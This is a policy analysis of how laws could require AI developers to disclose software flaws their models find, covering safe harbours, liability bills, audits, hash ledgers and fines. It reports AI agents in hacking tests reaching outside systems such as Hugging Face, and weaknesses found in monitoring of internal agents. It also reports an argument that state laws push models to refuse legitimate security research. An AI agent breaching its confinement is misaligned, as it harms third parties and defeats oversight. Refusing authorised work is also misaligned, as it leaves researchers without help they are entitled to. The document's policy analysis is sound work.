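Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them disclose the results, because they could no longer respond by testing less. In practice, regulators know too little about a firm's costs to choose the right amount of testing. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier.

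A general duty to search other people's software would be hard to justify. Lawmakers would have to say whose code each developer should examine, and a company could meet an hours requirement by running its cheapest model on code that others have already searched. A duty to properly examine records the company already has would be more practical.

A duty to disclose could require developers to check every hacking test for signs that a model had reached a real system or used an unknown flaw. Software could search the records for outside internet addresses, and a person could read any suspicious records. If 10,000 test runs produced 200 warnings and each took half an hour to read, one person would need about two and a half weeks. Such a check could have revealed the three intrusions that Anthropic found only after OpenAI's disclosure.

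The same approach would suit risk assessments, for which Arnold and Llerena want a minimum standard. The standard could cover the systems an agent can reach and the safeguards its developer has switched off. It would still miss dangers nobody had thought to include, so companies would need some protection for problems they found by going beyond it.

### Protecting the company that reports

A safe harbour can stop a regulator from fining a company that reports, stop a court from using the report as evidence, or stop victims from suing. The last is by far the most generous to the company. If Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI over the July breach because OpenAI had filed a report, Hugging Face would in effect bear the cost of encouraging OpenAI to disclose.

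The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is a better model. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and repairs the damage promptly. If the company found the violation some other way, the agency cuts that part by 75%. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

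The difference between 75% and 100% rewards companies for looking for problems, which a disclosure minimum also needs to do. Lawmakers could adapt this approach by waiving penalties for a safeguard failure that a developer found through its own regular tests and reported on time. They could bar anyone from using the report itself as evidence, as Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would, but leave victims free to rely on their own records. Protection should also end if the developer reports the same failure again after doing nothing about it.

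Such a safe harbour would help more with some reports than others. In the earlier example, it cut the added cost per flaw from 2 to 0.5, which assumes that legal risk made up three-quarters of that cost. That might be realistic for an escaped agent. For the flaw in the image library, nearly all the cost could be the reviewer's time, and only money or simpler paperwork would reduce it.

Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a company is not punished for finding a problem. For example, five developers could tell a regulator that their agents had reached outside systems a total of 14 times during tests. Combined reports would show trends, but the regulator couldn't ask what went wrong in a particular case. An intermediary could hold the names and pass questions to the right company. Reports of software flaws should normally name the company reporting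 them, because the maintainer may need help to reproduce the fault.

### Who pays for the checking?

Paid triage directly addresses the cost of staff time. If a specialist took five hours to check and write up each flaw and charged $100 an hour, handling the 6,009 flaws that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed would cost about $3 million. That is 3% of the $100 million in model credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. The hours and hourly rate are invented, and difficult flaws would take far longer, but the largest developers could evidently afford this work. A small security company or a university might not be able to, and a public fund could cover its costs.

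The fund should pay for checking, with no bonus for each flaw reported. The curl project used to reward outsiders for finding flaws, and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It ended the rewards in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many from people using AI to chase rewards. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, said the share of reports that proved genuine had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025.

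Paying maintainers would also help. A developer that has to send a volunteer project twelve reports could pay someone the project chooses to test them. Letting the project choose matters because a reviewer who depends on the developer for work may hesitate to reject its findings.

### Liability and the Hawley–Murphy bill

Companies will also consider how a report could be used against them in court. In the US the most relevant law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which was written with human hackers in mind. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They think prosecutors or victims could plausibly call it reckless to switch off a model's safeguards and test its hacking abilities near an outside network.

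A developer could reasonably point out that the recklessness clause the lawyers rely on still requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and that OpenAI had tried to confine its agents. But the lawyers also cite the 1991 appeal in *United States v. Morris*, where a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. He had released the program deliberately, which makes his case easier to prosecute than one against OpenAI would be.

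Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham reported on 1 October 2026 that they had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it a day later. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

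Under the "should have known" wording, a developer that skips a test can still be liable if a sensible company would have run it. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing. Developers of the leading models would also find it hard to deny knowing that their agents can hack, since they measure that ability and publish the results.

Operators' position is less clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless deployment", but 葉 describes an operator that knows its agent will recklessly cause damage. A test based on knowledge would reward an operator for not asking what its agent can do.

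Even a well-worded report can make a developer easier to sue. Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance of causing $10 million in damage, and a victim would have a 30% chance of proving that the developer should have known. The developer's expected liability is $300,000. Testing reveals the danger, and the report raises the victim's chance of success to 90%. If the developer can fix the problem so that the chance of an attack falls to 2%, its expected liability drops to $180,000, and testing saves money if it costs less than $120,000. If the developer cannot fix the problem and releases the agent anyway, its expected liability rises to $900,000.

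Liability therefore encourages testing when the developer can act on the result. It also gives the developer a good reason to withhold an agent it cannot make safe. But a developer that expects a bad result may avoid the test, so a safe harbour should keep the report out of court and a minimum duty should make some tests mandatory. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a record of careful analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness.

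Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed going further at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He wants consumers to be able to sue AI developers and operators over cyberattacks by their agents, and would make both strictly liable for serious injury or death, LaCasse reports. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, this makes voluntary and mandatory disclosure equivalent, because buyers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk. The firm still has a reason to learn about the risk, since it will bear the loss.

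That result would hold only partly for hacking. A hospital may never discover which company's agent broke in, and money cannot fully compensate a patient who was treated too late. Polinsky and Shavell also find that information becomes valuable again if people can use it to protect themselves, as the hospital could. Strict liability would weaken developers' incentive to stay ignorant, but victims would still need a warning.

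Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would help outside parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If Congress passed either this bill or the Hawley–Murphy bill without protecting reports, lawyers would have more reason to advise developers to write as little as possible.

### Could outside researchers lose access?

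Independent researchers may find problems that a developer chose not to look for, but they increasingly need frontier models to do so, and those models may refuse their requests. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by the researcher-rights project Disclose.io, argues that state AI laws could make refusals more common, although none of the ten measures regulates researchers or creates a new offence for them.

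The argument begins with the laws' requirement that developers plan for the risk that their models will help with a cyberattack. An ambiguous request, such as one to sort the results of a network scan, often doesn't show whether the user has permission. Refusing does the developer little harm, while helping an attacker could look like a failure to manage the risk. Most of the laws and bills don't encourage developers to check for permission before refusing.

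Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing hacking requests before any of the bills existed. The laws also concern disasters far larger than anything an authorised test would cause. But developers cannot know in advance which request will lead to such a disaster, so they restrict hacking ability in general.

Whether a disclosure law covers authorised security tests depends on its wording. Michigan's HB 4668 would cover a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and it does not distinguish between a criminal and a tester hired by the system's owner. California's law is narrower because it concerns attacks without meaningful human oversight, but an AI agent carrying out an authorised test might also work unsupervised for hours. Connecticut's law excludes authorised tests by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation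 or beyond what the owner authorised.

Connecticut's definition doesn't require a developer to help a researcher or protect the researcher's account. A safe harbour could bar developers from treating an authorised test as misuse once the researcher has shown permission, such as a signed agreement with the system's owner. Researchers shouldn't need permission to test open-source code running on their own computers. The safe harbour would also need to protect developers deceived by a forged agreement.

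Researchers also face legal risks. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, states can still prosecute, and a future administration could withdraw the policy. Researchers who could be sued for reporting a flaw and fined for not reporting it would be safer not looking for flaws at all. A disclosure minimum should therefore protect researchers who report flaws or jailbreaks in good faith, without requiring every individual researcher to report.

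## How could compliance be checked, and who would escape?

Suppose two developers each run a model over the image library, and neither reports anything to the volunteers. One developer's model found nothing, while the other's found the image flaw, which that company confirmed and decided not to report. A regulator cannot tell the two companies apart from outside, because an unreported flaw does no visible damage until someone else finds it.

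### What a hash can prove

A ledger of hashes like Anthropic's is a partial solution. Suppose a developer finds eleven flaws in March and publishes hashes for ten of them, and the regulator saves a copy of the page. In July an outsider reports one of the ten. The developer's document describing that flaw matches the saved hash, which shows that the developer had described the flaw by March. But the developer never published a hash for the eleventh, the image flaw, so its ledger looks the same as that of a company that found only ten.

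A law could make omissions harder by requiring the search software to record a hash of every candidate in a ledger automatically, before anyone reads the candidate. Each entry could include the hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry would break the chain. A developer could still run a search on a computer that isn't connected to the ledger, but would have to plan the concealment in advance.

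A ledger also depends on consistent records. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings while its ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the listed reveal dates were not always the days the public could first read the details. A legal duty would have to specify how soon each entry must appear.

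### Logs and audits

Logs of model use can reveal findings that a company left out of its ledger. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search twelve core parts of Windows. A program that the models could not reach recorded every crash, whether or not they reported it. GPT-6 Sol caused 431 crashes and filed 138 reports, which described 116 distinct flaws. An inspector with a log like this could ask about the crashes that never led to a report, though many would be repeats.

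Crash logs miss flaws that don't cause crashes, such as the one in Ghost, so the inspector would also need the record of the model's work. When a customer runs the search, that record should stay with the customer, for the same reason that the customer should be the one to report.

An auditor could check a random sample instead of reading everything. If a company failed to report 1% of its confirmed flaws, a random sample of 300 confirmed flaws would include at least one unreported flaw about 95% of the time. The auditor must draw the sample from the original logs, because a list prepared by the company could leave out the unreported flaws.

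Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, though the developer may make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

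However, the audit covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, and the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. An auditor would check whether the developer follows its own published plan for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported every incident to the state. A disclosure minimum should require the audit to cover these reports too.

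The developer also chooses its auditor, which may hope to be hired again. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal under which the government would license and oversee auditors, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea. Licensing would help if the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that repeatedly missed obvious omissions.

### Employees who know

An employee may know about a flaw that is missing from every record an auditor sees. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but its rules on catastrophic risk would rarely apply to a software flaw. California's general whistleblower law would be more useful. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. If companies were legally required to report confirmed flaws, the existing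 whistleblower law would protect an engineer who told the authorities about a hidden one.

SB 53 would not protect contractors from retaliation. An earlier version covered them, but lawmakers removed that provision, according to a California Legislature analysis. This is a serious gap for software flaws because Anthropic relies on outside firms to check many of its findings. LawAI says California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though employees can also sue for damages. Illinois adopted similar protections, but New York's RAISE Act has none.

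Whistleblowers are most likely to expose a deliberate decision that several people know about. They cannot expose a finding that nobody has read.

### Running the search again

A regulator could also run the same model on the same code and compare the results with the company's reports, but a model does not find the same flaws every time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) had several versions of Claude scan ten small programs five times each. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's conventional scanner also reports, 134 appeared in all five scans, but of the 161 other findings, some of them false alarms, 80 appeared only once.

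Results are similar for larger programs. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of models and tools on a commercial-scale codebase. On average, one run recovered between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of the image library Pillow with a small model. Any three scans recovered about 76% of everything found in all ten, and any five about 86%. Five flaws within the scanner's reach later became public. The ten scans together found four of them, but a typical scan found only one.

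A single discrepancy proves very little. If a model finds a flaw in 60% of runs, a company that searched once had a 40% chance of honestly missing it, while one that searched five times had only a 1% chance. So the regulator needs to know how many times the company searched and with which tools. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol reported 67% fewer flaws without a disassembler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable instructions.

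A large discrepancy is harder to explain than a small one. If the regulator identifies 50 flaws, each of which the model finds 60% of the time, one honest search should have found about 30, and a company that reported five would have to justify the difference.

### Waiting for someone else to find the flaw

When an outsider publishes a flaw, the regulator can check whether a developer's records already contained it. The Windows experiment suggests that regulators could often have this opportunity. The models searched a December 2025 version of Windows and produced 248 findings, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. By September 2026, Microsoft's updates had blocked the attacks for 138 of them. If a company had made those findings in December and not disclosed them, more than half would have given a regulator reason to check its records within nine months.

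That share would probably be lower for a small library, which attracts far fewer researchers than Windows. The method also depends on the records surviving, so the law would have to require companies to keep them for several years.

Garrity found 18 entries in Anthropic's ledger for flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. For each one, an inspector could ask when the company confirmed the flaw and why it had not reported it sooner. The entries aren't evidence that Anthropic hid anything, because someone else may have been faster.

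### Models used only inside the company

A regulator cannot repeat a company's search for vulnerabilities without access to the model it used. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and so were the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. A duty to disclose should therefore apply to everything the company finds, whether or not it has released the model.

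*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular reports on models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as research or producing training data. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, how staff use them, their safeguards and who oversees them. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the details.

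One of the proposed questions is how far internal models are ahead of public ones in areas such as hacking, but none covers how many flaws those models have found in other people's software. Adding that number would take little extra work, since a company subject to a disclosure minimum would already have to count the flaws.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify such reports without access. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This argument is reasonable for claims that an accident might disprove, such as that a person supervises every agent. It is less convincing when a company hides a flaw, because an outsider who finds the flaw later won't know that the company found it first.

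Giving inspectors access to developers' internal systems is a better way to check compliance. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. One METR researcher also spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An inspector with similar access could sample the logs of internal vulnerability searches and check whether each finding was reported.

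### Who would escape?

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free and run it without the developer monitoring its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot undo the release of such a model. A law that covers operators would still apply to a bank that runs one, but it would be almost impossible to enforce against a person running one at home.

These models are already useful for finding flaws. The table shows the results of the Windows experiment, in which each model had the same output limit.

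| Model | Weights | Distinct flaws found | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | $2,478 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 13 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | $92 |

The best closed models found far more flaws, but DeepSeek's model cost about $11 per flaw found. Kim and colleagues ran each model only once on each part of Windows, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

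Other tests also put open-weight models behind, though by less than a year. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, names GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model only four months older that Anthropic used in its Firefox work. Kimi K3 did worse. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint UK–US test, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

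Several of these models come from foreign developers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3 with OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A US regulator could fine Z.ai if it had customers or property in the United States, but would otherwise have little power over it. China limits the sharing of unpublished flaws abroad, so a Chinese developer could obey a US duty to tell the software's maker about a flaw, but not a duty to send the details to a US agency.

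Small companies escape the heavier duties in state AI laws. LawAI reports that OpenAI was the only company publicly known in January 2026 to meet California's definition of a large frontier developer. More companies have probably qualified since. But a revenue threshold is a poor way to identify who finds flaws, because a search of Windows can cost $208. A fairer rule would require every company that confirms a serious flaw to send the maintainer a short report, and require audits and quarterly returns only from companies that find many.

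Brokers buy and resell software flaws, often to governments, and they don't have to train or run a model to do so. A law could bar covered companies and their staff from selling a flaw before telling the software's maintainer. It would not stop an independent researcher from using a downloaded model to find a flaw and then selling that flaw, and governments that buy flaws would probably resist a wider ban. Criminals would ignore any duty to report, but a developer might still have to report criminal misuse of a model it hosts.

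### How much would still be covered?

The three leading closed models made 197 of the 248 findings in the Windows experiment, or 79%. A duty on a few large developers could therefore cover much of what AI can find today, as long as it also applied to customers with special access, such as the Glasswing partners.

The duty would be most useful as an early warning. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind closed ones, anyone who downloads one next summer will be able to find some of the flaws that closed models find now. Reports from the large developers would give maintainers a few months to fix those flaws first. The warning would be incomplete, because different models often find different flaws. Of 70 distinct flaws that still worked on the September version of Windows, only 16 had been found by more than one model.

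### Penalties

A fine has to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose it costs $500 to write up a flaw, and the regulator finds one in 20 hidden flaws. Hiding flaws then saves a company money, on average, if the fine is less than $10,000 per flaw found.

If a disclosure law copied Illinois's maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, it would have to define whether each undisclosed flaw is a separate violation. A company that hid 1,000 flaws might face a maximum fine of $1 million if they counted as one violation, or almost $3 billion if they counted separately. A fine for each flaw, with a ceiling based on revenue, would be more predictable.

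The penalty for reporting a flaw late should be much smaller than the penalty for hiding it. Suppose the fine for hiding a flaw is $100,000 and the chance of detection is again 5%, so hiding it costs the company $5,000 on average. If the late fee is $1,000 a day, a company that is already a week late would owe $7,000 for reporting and would do better to say nothing. The late fee should stop rising well below $5,000.

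| What the company did | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Dismissed a real flaw by mistake and recorded its reason | No fine if it reports promptly once it learns of the mistake |
| Reported a confirmed flaw late | A small daily fee, up to perhaps $2,000 |
| Failed to keep logs, or deleted them | A substantial fine, even if nobody can show that it hid a flaw |
| Knowingly hid a confirmed flaw | A large fine for each flaw |

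The fine for missing logs is essential, because otherwise a company could avoid the largest penalty by destroying the evidence.

Illinois already protects some honest mistakes by exempting reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading statements about risk. The exemption does not cover a missed incident report, though the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation was. A disclosure law could protect reviewers' mistakes more directly by requiring them to give a one-line reason whenever they dismiss a finding, such as "an attacker would already need the administrator's password". An inspector could then test a sample of those reasons. Two wrong dismissals out of 50 would look like ordinary error, but 40 would suggest the company was dismissing flaws to avoid reporting them.
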